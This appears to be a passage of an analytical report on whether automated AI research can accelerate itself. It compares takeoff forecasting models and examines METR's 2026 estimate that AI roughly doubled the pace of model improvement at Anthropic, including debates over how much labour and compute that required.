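Even $200 worth of computing depends on decades of work by chipmakers. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that hardware held AI back for most of its history, because many of the ideas came long before anyone could test them. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text. Frank Rosenblatt invented an artificial neuron in 1957 and was discussing deep networks by 1962.

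MIT FutureTech estimates the price of a 10²⁶-operation training run on hardware from three different years. The last column applies the same price changes to the 2017 transformer experiments, starting from a price of $200 today.

| Year | A run of 10²⁶ operations | The 2017 transformer experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | $9 billion trillion | about $17 quadrillion |
| 2012 | $12 billion | about $23,000 |
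| 2026 | $105 million | about $200 |

The larger of the two 2017 transformers would have taken about 1.5 billion years to train on ENIAC, the American computer behind the 1946 estimate. Someone who had thought of the transformer in 1946 could not have found out whether it worked, however talented they were.

By 2012, the price of chips can't have been the main obstacle to testing a transformer. A university department could have afforded the $23,000 test, yet nobody published the design for another five years. Researchers in 2012 also lacked some of the later ideas and software. Cost was still an obstacle to using a transformer at scale, since a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost $12 billion.

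Hindsight also shapes this history somewhat. We remember Shannon's and Rosenblatt's ideas because they turned out to matter, but researchers at the time couldn't know which ideas would. MIT FutureTech accepts that some important algorithms were still missing. It makes the more careful claim that researchers with better hardware would have found those algorithms sooner, because impressive results would have shown them where to look.

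The same history makes Byrnes's scenario more plausible now than before. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. At MIT FutureTech's prices, that much computing cost about $36 million in 2012 and costs about $315,000 today. If a brain-like algorithm needs about as much compute as a brain, small groups have only recently been able to afford a full attempt, so the lack of success in 2012 is weak evidence about the next ten years.

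Small groups can also rent much more computing power today than the transformer's inventors used. Renting ten H100s for a month costs about $11,000 and provides about 10²² operations, 250 times as many as all the experiments in the 2017 paper used.

### Finding, proving and exploiting an idea

A discovery can take few resources at one stage and many at another. The first stage is finding the idea and seeing the first sign that it works. The second is proving that the benefit holds at the scale where people want to use it. The third is exploiting the idea by training and running the models that make it valuable.

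| Stage | Transformer | Byrnes's brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Eight authors and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, plus earlier work on attention | Decades of neuroscience and AI research |
| Proving | Comparisons at a range of sizes over several years | Up to 30 person-years and perhaps ten H100s |
| Exploiting | Training runs of 10²⁵ operations or more | Little beyond the chips used to prove it |

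One important test of the transformer came three years later, when Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers and LSTMs of many sizes in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and found that the two architectures' losses followed different curves. Finding the transformer took tiny inputs, but the inputs to the other two stages grew to billions of dollars.

A small team could plausibly find the transformer's successor next month. With 10²² operations, it could also gather some evidence that the design works better. The team couldn't train a frontier model, but it wouldn't have to, because the large laboratories already own the chips to do so. A company convinced by the team's results could use the new design in its next big run without buying anything extra, though it might have to rewrite software tuned for transformers.

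A sudden advance needs large inputs at the later stages, but they don't have to be larger than they are now. The transformer's inventors had nothing like the data centres that companies have since built for it, and those data centres would work just as well for many other designs. This undermines the strict version of the claim that a sudden advance needs much larger inputs.

Needing only small inputs doesn't make a breakthrough more likely in a given month, though. In the earlier illustration, the chance of an advance as big as the transformer in any three months is just under 3%, however little the advance costs. Cheaper hardware might raise that chance somewhat by letting more people test their ideas. A forecaster who expects the breakthrough in a particular season still needs to explain why the odds would rise so sharply then, and the most obvious explanation is a surge in research inputs.

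## What do forecasts assume when progress increases its own inputs?

Some forecasters set research inputs from outside their models. They may assume that headcount will keep tripling every year, or that compute will follow a company's spending plans, as in the time-horizon forecast by Whitfill and colleagues. In other forecasts, better AI supplies more research labour, which improves AI further, so the growth of the inputs is a result of the model instead of an assumption.

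Some models combine the two. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), compute keeps growing at its current rate while AI takes over more and more of the research. The model's assumptions are deliberately conservative, but most simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035.

### The loop with hardware fixed

Suppose a laboratory has automated all its research and its stock of chips stays the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so labour is proportional to algorithmic efficiency, A. With a weight of α on labour and constant experimental compute, research effort is proportional to A^α. The law of idea production becomes:

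g_A ∝ (A^α)^λ × A^(−β) = A^(αλ − β)

Progress accelerates if the extra labour adds more than depletion takes away, so αλ has to be larger than β:

r_L = αλ / β > 1

Forecasters usually call this ratio r too, but the subscript L (for labour) distinguishes it here from the earlier r = λ/β, which applies when labour and compute grow together. If r is 1 and labour has half the weight, r_L is 0.5, and the loop slows down.

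Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. This rate is faster than the pretraining estimates because Forethought's definition of software also covers data, fine-tuning, scaffolding and inference-time techniques. If full automation makes progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − αλ) times as long as the one before. The table uses αλ = 0.3, from the weights in Forethought's formula.

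| Doubling of software | r_L = 0.7 | r_L = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11.4 days | 11.4 days |
| Second | 12.5 days | 10.7 days |
| Third | 13.6 days | 10.1 days |
| Tenth | 25 days | 6.7 days |
| Twentieth | 62 days | 3.7 days |
| All twenty together | 605 days | 137 days |

The first doubling gives both laboratories twice the labour, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.3, or 1.23. Depletion then slows it by a factor of 1.35 if r_L is 0.7, and by 1.16 if r_L is 1.4. The second and third doublings have the same effects. After three doublings, both laboratories' software is eight times as efficient, and the difference between them becomes obvious only much later, because the laboratory with the higher r_L is only five days ahead at this point.

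Even the slowing loop completes about 15 doublings in its first year, compared with four a year before automation. The accelerating loop would complete infinitely many doublings within 198 days, which is impossible, so a model of it needs some limit on how good software can get.

### Which came first

After three rounds, each laboratory also has eight times the labour. The model makes labour proportional to software whatever the value of r_L, so a plot of labour against software would look the same for both laboratories, even though returns are twice as high in one as in the other. An economist could infer the returns to research only from the timing of the doublings.

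Large research inputs that accompany a sudden advance may be a result of it rather than a requirement for it. If a laboratory ends a year with a new architecture and a million artificial researchers, the researchers may have found the architecture, or the architecture may have made it possible to run so many researchers. In *AI 2027*, the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 come after the March breakthrough, which helped to produce them, so counting them as inputs to that breakthrough would greatly overstate the inputs it required.

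Faster progress can increase research inputs, and larger inputs can then speed up progress, so a forecast that uses each to explain the other isn't circular. But something has to start this loop by making AI good enough to do research, and a forecaster has to explain that first step without relying on the loop.

### Where the extra labour comes from

Forethought's main simulation starts after full automation, so it skips the period when AI can do only part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, covers that period. It assumes a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed supply of chips to run AI researchers. It divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on those tasks.

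Progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit progress. With the paper's value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research output about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

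Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that has to exceed 1:

- **Efficiency.** AI's efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the growth rates is 1.07, barely enough.
- **Capability.** METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that comes from more training compute, the ratio is 3.45.

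When Tadepalli varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough. The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates, so, as Tadepalli notes, it isn't the probability that progress will accelerate.

*GATE* measures research input by the money spent on software research rather than the number of researchers, which makes it unnecessary to separate human from artificial labour. Epoch AI, which built the model, describes its core as an automation feedback loop driven by investment. AI automates tasks across the economy, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and more research. This loop is slower than the one inside a laboratory, but it can increase the amount of hardware, which the other two models hold constant.

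### How much credit compute deserves

To predict what labour can do alone, a forecaster has to decide how much of past progress came from compute. Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate this for language models soon after DeepSeek released V3. Greenblatt estimated that algorithms had improved 3.5-fold a year, while hardware had grown fourfold and labour 1.6-fold after adjusting for weaker recruits and overlap. Greenblatt also guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6.

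The combined inputs then grew 2.3-fold a year (4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6), so r is ln 3.5 / ln 2.3, or about 1.5. With compute fixed, r_L is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, just too low for acceleration. Greenblatt's first calculation had supported acceleration, but another commenter found a mistake in it and Greenblatt accepted the correction.

Then Tom Davidson of Forethought argued that better algorithms make each copy smarter as well as cheaper to run, so doubling algorithmic efficiency gives about two doublings of research labour. That would raise r_L to 1.8. Greenblatt largely agreed, and put the chance that software alone could drive an explosion at about 60%. Davidson's own estimate also varied widely, depending on his judgements about what to adjust for. It started at 1.4, based on computer vision, rose to about 4 after adjustments for smarter models and better post-training, and fell to 1.2 after adjustments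 for fixed hardware and steeper diminishing returns.

If only near-frontier experiments matter, and their number has hardly grown, then labour accounts for nearly all past progress. In Greenblatt's original calculation, r_L would then rise from 0.9 to about 2.7. Sceptics use the same observation to argue that a shortage of experiments will stop the loop. It supports their argument only if labour is a poor substitute for experiments, whereas Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour is a fairly good substitute.

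*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli acknowledges as a major limitation. It therefore attributes to researchers progress that their growing supply of chips helped to produce. If experimental compute had half the weight among research inputs and had grown 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, the efficiency ratio with compute then held fixed would be about 0.45 instead of 1.07. That would change a result that looks finely balanced into a fairly clear no.

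### A loop that runs on taste

If experiments are scarce, a laboratory can still progress faster by choosing them better. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, treats this skill, called research taste, as a separate factor in the feedback loop. It models research effort as taste multiplied by the rate at which the laboratory can run experiments, which depends on coding labour and experimental compute.

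The model has three stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers in research taste, and finally improves itself without needing human researchers. More coding labour helps less and less because the project runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest scenarios therefore usually depend on a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the last.

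If taste doubles m times for each doubling of software, progress accelerates when m is larger than β, a condition that resembles r_L > 1. With the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose in December 2025, this happened in 38% of simulations.

Hardly any data exist on m. The model places an AI's taste on the human scale, which it extends far beyond the best human. In the December version, the top researchers had 3.7 times the taste of the median one. We can only guess whether a mind three times as far above the median would choose experiments 50 times as well. Taste comes partly from seeing the results of experiments. If an unfamiliar architecture makes old intuitions less reliable, taste could fall just after a breakthrough and need more experiments to recover.

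### Limits and training time

Forethought assumes that software can become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient after full automation. A gain of about 10⁴ would make training as efficient as human learning, and the rest is largely guesswork. Forethought also assumes that r_L falls in equal steps as software improves, reaching zero at the limit.

With an initial speed-up of 8, the median r_L of 1.2, αλ = 0.3 and a limit of 10¹⁰, progress accelerates for only five or six doublings, and the doubling time never falls below ten days. The laboratory completes about 22 doublings in the first year, compared with 32 if it had kept up the initial eightfold pace. In a middling case, then, the rapid progress comes from the initial jump in labour, and the feedback loop only partly sustains it.

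*GATE* also assumes that software progress slows as it approaches a ceiling, and it adds several limits on hardware. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs disproportionately more, since a chip factory can take around two years to build and chips lose about 30% of their value a year. In the long run, how much heat the Earth can shed also limits total hardware.

Laboratories also need time to train new models. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began to simulate training runs explicitly, since a better algorithm can't contribute to research until a laboratory has trained a model with it. The change made the fastest scenarios less likely. The delay especially affects new architectures. A company can add a better tool to an existing model within a day, but a new network design usually needs a new training run. Some designs can avoid this, as Hao and colleagues showed by converting an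 ordinary transformer to vector reasoning.

### The speeds they give

| Model | Research labour | Compute for experiments | Research taste | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Grows with software | Fixed | Not separate | About a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year |
| *GATE* | Part of research spending | Part of research spending | Not separate | Artificial general intelligence in 2034 with median settings |
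| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Fixed number of people, plus AI on fixed chips | Left out | Counts only as efficiency | Lasting acceleration in 49% of simulated cases |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | People and coding agents | A set share of a changing total | Drives the fastest scenarios | Lifland's overall view: a 30% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year |

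These results measure different things, so they can't be ranked by speed. Forethought's "three years" means as much total AI progress as three years would bring at recent rates, achieved by software alone. Forethought gives about a 40% chance of that happening within four months, and about a 20% chance of ten years of progress within one year. The 2034 date for *GATE* comes from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

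The AI Futures forecasts have since become much more aggressive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a METR estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic to calculate that AI was making it 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even under their most aggressive set of assumptions.

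The forecasters kept the model but discarded every simulation that didn't match the new figure. In the remaining simulations, the median arrival date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers is February 2027. Extending the recent trend in research taste, with no further feedback from automation, gives July or September 2027. The feedback explains only part of that gap, because the remaining simulations also tend to start with better research taste. The predictions get later if the simulations must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. All the forecasters now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

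The filtering is a reasonable stopgap, but I wouldn't rely heavily on a date as precise as February. The surviving simulations come from a part of the model that its makers had considered very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues say that their analysis of what went wrong is highly preliminary and led to no strong conclusions. If the error is in the model's structure, choosing different settings won't fix it.

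### Brakes on the loop

Nathan Lambert doubts that AI progress will speed up AI research unimpeded. *State of play of AI progress*, his 2025 reply to *AI 2027* in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that rapid automated research would require compute efficiency and implementation to be the only bottlenecks. But researchers also look through data, build intuitions and launch risky training runs on a hunch. Lambert expects AI systems to be good at improving narrow scores, which is useful but isn't how someone decides to train GPT-3.

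While developing the Tülu 3 models, Lambert's team found that a small set of synthetic examples of following instructions also improved the models' mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by making steady improvements towards a target. An automated laboratory might still make such finds by trying many more datasets, if it had the compute to test them.

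Lambert also thinks that laboratories are unlikely to give AI systems doing research free use of billions of dollars of compute, because most of it goes to fairly safe improvements for the next model. Managers could therefore refuse an AI the chips for a large test even if it were able to find a new architecture.

Interconnects suggests checking whether research accelerates itself by looking at the share of compute companies give it. If it does, that share would rise, so a fall would count against the argument. OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025, but research still took most of Anthropic's compute in early 2026. Lambert's prediction that there would be no obvious acceleration also looks less plausible after METR's estimate for Anthropic.

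Lambert also argues that progress has followed compute too closely for the loop to sustain itself. But labour and compute grew together for years, so that correlation doesn't show what labour could do with fixed compute.

### Breaking the loop on purpose

An experiment can separate cause from effect because the experimenter chooses the inputs. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams random compute budgets, which would separate the effect of compute on progress from the effect of progress on compute. If a coin toss decides which team gets more chips, that team's success can't be the reason it got them.

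Varying AI labour instead, as Chan et al. suggest, would measure αλ, the effect of extra labour on the pace of research, but not β, so it couldn't show whether r_L is above 1. To estimate depletion, an experimenter would have to start some teams from the algorithms of 2023 and others from those of 2026, without knowledge of later discoveries, and compare how much work the same percentage improvement took. This would be nearly impossible with people, because they can't forget what they have read, but it might be possible with AI models trained only on older text.

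Greenblatt suggested a cheaper option: companies would give Epoch AI their figures on staff, experimental compute and algorithmic improvements, and Epoch AI would publish only the conclusions. Greenblatt thought companies were unlikely to agree. The figures would still reflect the feedback loop between progress and its inputs, but they would be far better than outsiders' guesses. According to Tadepalli, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would by itself remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions for acceleration hold, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

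### What a modeller has to decide

Forecasters must first decide which inputs can grow. Holding chips fixed while labour grows isolates the effect of software, but companies plan to keep buying chips. If compute grows too, a loop with r_L slightly below 1 may no longer slow down, and it is harder to tell how much of the speed comes from automated research.

Forecasts also make assumptions about how inputs are allocated. *GATE* assumes a planner who knows the future and maximises the value of everyone's consumption over time. Users can make the planner undervalue research, as a company might when its competitors share the benefits. The AI Futures model assigns fixed shares of compute to training, experiments and coding agents. Neither models a manager's decision about whether to give an untested architecture a month on the company's best chips.

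A modeller also has to decide whether architectures arrive smoothly or in jumps. Suppose a new design suddenly lets the same chips run ten times as many equally good AI researchers. In the model behind the first table, this jump also uses up the improvements that a tenfold gain would normally require. The growth rate afterwards would therefore be about a quarter lower than before if r_L is 0.7, and about a fifth higher if r_L is 1.4. If the new design brings enough easy improvements of its own to prevent any depletion, the growth rate would double in both cases.

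All four models assume that software progress is smooth, so none of them can predict when a new architecture will arrive. Forethought expects that AI progress, averaged over a year, won't be 30 times as fast as it has been, but makes an exception for "a major paradigm shift", which its simulation doesn't include.

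## What did the 2026 speed-up at Anthropic require in labour and compute?

The feedback models all start from an assumed speed-up. In November 2026, METR published a measured one, estimating that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Other researchers have since used that figure to work out how much labour and compute the speed-up required.

### Eleven weeks at the company

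METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on a stay at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

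The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models affect this result. An earlier estimate, published with one of Anthropic's Haiku models, was about 1.7. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. A one-time jump in research effort could explain that pattern, but a lasting increase in the rate of progress requires inputs that keep growing faster than before.

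Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores also change the estimate, giving values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which could make its recent growth look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. The latest scores are also less informative because models now get close to full marks on many of the tests. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

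METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose by 90% and AI caused 80% of that rise, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure that Lifland and colleagues used to filter their forecasts. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

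Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This matters to anyone who expects scarce compute to stop the process, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the details of bottlenecks, along with the estimates of algorithmic progress and several intermediate measures. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

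The public evidence for 1.9 therefore comes from one company's index, and the 80% figure depends on trusting METR. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had at least not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) asks how much more researchers must be getting done if AI has doubled the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

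The first step separates software from hardware. Effective compute grows through both, so if only software speeds up, its growth has to more than double for the total to double. Suppose software made up a share s of the earlier growth. The required speed-up of software progress is then:

(1 + s) / s

This is 2.5 if s is two-thirds and 3 if s is one-half, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

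In the second step, Cotra estimates the labour needed for the faster software progress, using the Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights for labour and experimental compute. If compute stays on its old path, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9.

The third step accounts for depletion. Because the human workforce is growing no faster than it used to, the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary uplift is about tenfold.

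The amount that depletion adds depends heavily on how long the faster pace has lasted. The table shows this amount for a laboratory whose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, assuming that returns to research (r) and the duplication parameter (λ) both equal 1.

| Speed-up of software progress | Labour needed at once | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4x | 6.9x | 12x |
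| 2.5x | 6.3x | 14x | 32x |
| 3x | 9x | 27x | 81x |

A tenfold uplift is near the low end of these figures. It is consistent with a speed-up that is small, recent or both, or with a field where ideas run out more slowly than r = 1 implies. To keep software progress at 2.5 times the old pace for half a year through labour alone, a laboratory would need an uplift of more than 30, far above the highest uplift reported from Anthropic.

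A tenfold uplift is as if every researcher had ten working days for each day in the outside world, which Cotra stresses is not the same as having ten times the staff. By Forethought's formula, matching a tenfold increase in speed by hiring would take about 46 times as many researchers. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speed-up by hiring any number of people.

The calculation can't show that the speed-up *required* ten times the labour, because it assumes that its formula relating progress to inputs is correct. To test the formula, we would need separate evidence of how much more work Anthropic's researchers now get done.

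### What the staff report

Cotra finds that the tenfold figure "lines up surprisingly well" with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate that internal models give them an uplift of about 12 times. The median answer in a March 2026 staff survey was 4 times. Either the uplift tripled in about eight months, or the two numbers measure different things.

The second possibility is serious. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt examined the survey in April and distinguished several meanings of "uplift". It can mean how much faster everyone would have to work to make up for losing AI, which is what Cotra needs. It can also mean how many extra colleagues would be as useful as AI, or how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without it. The last measure is often inflated, because people with AI do many small jobs they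 would otherwise have skipped. Kwa gives the example of a METR colleague who redid a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

In April, Greenblatt guessed that staff worked as if they were 1.55 times faster, or 1.75 times faster for research engineering alone. Greenblatt also believed that well-informed employees who had thought about the question would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

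METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's surveys too, in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". People also judge their own speed badly, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. The agreement between 10 and 12 therefore only weakly supports Cotra's calculation, especially as 10 was a rough guess.

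Kwa's estimate from code output, about 2.5 in July, is much lower than 12. It covers only the help that AI gives with code, and it predates the models Anthropic was using by October. A controlled comparison would be better than either estimate, but the 1.8-fold gain in METR's fixed-task pilot comes from comparing one AI model with another on a single script.

### Two ways to reach the same speed

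Greenblatt had already worked out in April what a doubling would take. In this formula, software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast researchers work, and compute means the compute used for experiments. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. Algorithmic progress therefore has to become 2.5 times as fast for the overall pace to double (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2).

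A laboratory can make software progress 2.5 times as fast by raising labour alone, but this takes 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3 times as much labour. If it also raises compute by a factor of 2.5, it needs only 2.5 times the labour, because the exponents add up to 1. The increase in compute thus cuts the labour requirement by more than half.

The next table applies the formula to METR's estimates, leaving out depletion. "On trend" means experimental compute grew no faster than it would have without the acceleration.

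| Estimate of overall pace | Software pace | Labour needed, compute on trend | Labour and compute needed, both raised equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest under other analysis choices) | 1.15x | 1.3x | 1.15x |
| 1.4x (all developers included) | 1.6x | 2.4x | 1.6x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 2.35x | 4.7x | 2.35x |
| 2x (METR's rounded judgement) | 2.5x | 5.3x | 2.5x |
| 2.9x (highest under other analysis choices) | 3.85x | 12x | 3.85x |

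Converting the uncertainty about output into labour makes it much larger. A range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the overall pace corresponds to anything from a third more labour to twelve times as much.

The labour required also depends on the exponents. Greenblatt considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour, with compute's exponent bringing the total to 1. If only labour increased, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times as much labour with an exponent of 0.7 and 21 times as much with 0.3. If labour and compute grew by the same factor, each would need to be 2.5 times as large, whatever the exponents. Redwood Research mentions two other estimates of the uplift needed. It was about 8 in the AI Futures Project's model, while Anthropic thought in April that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it then saw, or about 40 if that uplift was the survey's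 4.

Nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift of 40, yet the pace has apparently doubled. The company may have underestimated how much labour contributes, or its survey may not have measured the kind of uplift such a formula uses. Inputs other than labour may also have risen.

### Who bought the chips?

Tadepalli argues for that last possibility. Researchers who work faster have more ideas ready to test, so another chip for experiments becomes more valuable to the company. In Greenblatt's formula, the value of an extra chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the price of compute stays the same, the company profits most by buying chips until it has K times as much compute, which restores the old ratio.

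To make software progress 2.5 times as fast, a laboratory multiplies both labour and compute by 2.5. Labour contributes a factor of 2.5^0.55, or 1.66, and compute contributes 2.5^0.45, or 1.51. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%, in proportion to their exponents.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the resulting shares. Of the 80% that METR credits to AI, 44 percentage points stay with AI and 36 go to additional R&D compute. The causes of the other 20% remain unknown. AI's share thus falls below half, though the measured speed-up is unchanged.

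METR's interviews provide some support. One interviewee described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said that researchers were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." As Tadepalli reads it, METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause but did not rule out faster growth in research compute. METR also expected no serious shortage of experimental compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to add more.

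The weakest assumption is that compute has a constant price. Each further chip, whether bought or taken from other work, probably costs more than the one before. Tadepalli concedes this and calculates that AI would earn 80% of the joint credit only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold each time the amount of compute doubled. Under the formula, a company facing such prices would add only about 50% more compute if its researchers became four times as productive.

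The result also depends on how well labour can replace compute. If the two are harder to substitute for each other than Greenblatt's formula assumes, as the interviews suggest, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost quadruples with every doubling. When each input is of little use without the other, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute even at a high price.

Another objection is that Anthropic may not have had time to adjust. Chips take months to arrive, and moving them between teams also takes time. But AI would get 80% of the joint credit only if the company had made less than a third of the best possible adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by that, since frontier laboratories constantly reconsider how to divide their compute. This argument is persuasive for chips the company already has, but less so for chips it would have to buy.

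METR's figure could also be right if labour had a weight of 0.9 and compute only 0.1. Tadepalli finds this implausible because, on Epoch AI's estimates, laboratories spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If they divide their spending sensibly, labour's weight should be below 0.55.

METR and Tadepalli may not disagree much about what happened. METR may have credited AI with the effects of extra compute because the compute would have been far less useful without AI to write the experiments. That is a defensible way to estimate what would have happened without AI, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which inputs a similar speed-up would take, since a laboratory that copied Anthropic's AI tools but not its chips would get only part of the speed-up. The distinction also affects how Anthropic's safety policy applies. As Cotra describes it, the policy has a threshold that is crossed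 when progress doubles because AI is automating research, rather than because of compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, but that is much less clear under Tadepalli's accounting.

Compute could also explain part of the disagreement about uplift. If R&D compute rose in step with labour, the main estimate requires an uplift of only 2.35 before depletion, close to Kwa's 2.5. If compute stayed on trend, it requires 4.7, and depletion raises that towards the 10 or 12 that Cotra and the staff suggest. Extra compute also reduces the labour needed to offset depletion. The earlier table gives labour and compute equal weights, so every labour requirement in it falls to its square root if compute rises by the same factor as labour. Half a year at 2.5 times the old pace would then take 5.7 times as much of both inputs, instead of 32 times as much labour alone.

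### Did R&D compute outgrow its trend?

Tadepalli uses a formula to derive what Anthropic should have done, but whether the company actually did it isn't public.

Since the old pace already depended on growing compute, R&D compute can help explain the acceleration only if it rose above its previous trend. Josh You found that the company's total compute spending was growing fourfold a year. If R&D compute had been growing at the same rate, it would have had to grow tenfold within the year to end at 2.5 times its trend.

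Anthropic's compute may have grown faster than fourfold a year. According to its share-offering documents, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.2 times its average quarterly compute bill in the first half of the year. Fourfold annual growth would have produced an increase of only about 1.7 times over that interval. But the two figures may not cover the same costs, both include serving customers, and spending may not grow at the same rate as computing power. The third quarter also came late in the year that METR measured, so a surge then could have contributed to only part of the speed-up.

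A yearly record of the compute Anthropic used for experiments would help settle this more than refining the exponents would. A figure for a single year wouldn't be enough, because the argument is about growth. METR studied data on training compute and had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic says it plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor measures such as compute allocation.

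Kwa imagines Anthropic reaching a labour uplift of 3.5 and eight times the compute within two years. Under Greenblatt's exponents, research would then run 5.1 times as fast, before accounting for depletion. AI's contribution alone would only double the pace, so a threshold based solely on that contribution might not be crossed before then.

### General progress and new architectures

Anthropic's 2026 speed-up is good evidence that research inputs can grow quickly once AI does much of the work. Even the lower estimates of uplift imply that researchers got about twice as much done, which would normally take a large company years of hiring. The speed-up is weaker evidence that the inputs *had* to grow this much, because the labour estimates depend heavily on the formula used and on how much compute grew, which is unknown.

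None of this is specific to architecture. AECI measures results on well-specified tasks, and a higher score could come from better training data, more effective reinforcement learning or many small efficiency gains in an ordinary transformer. Bot Mutiny notes that METR published no acceleration figures for individual stages of training.

The kind of help AI gives also makes a new design seem less likely. Kwa reports that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, it said the acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. By October, according to METR, AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". Faster engineering helps researchers test a proposed architecture but not come up with one, and one of METR's interviewees listed ideas as a remaining bottleneck.

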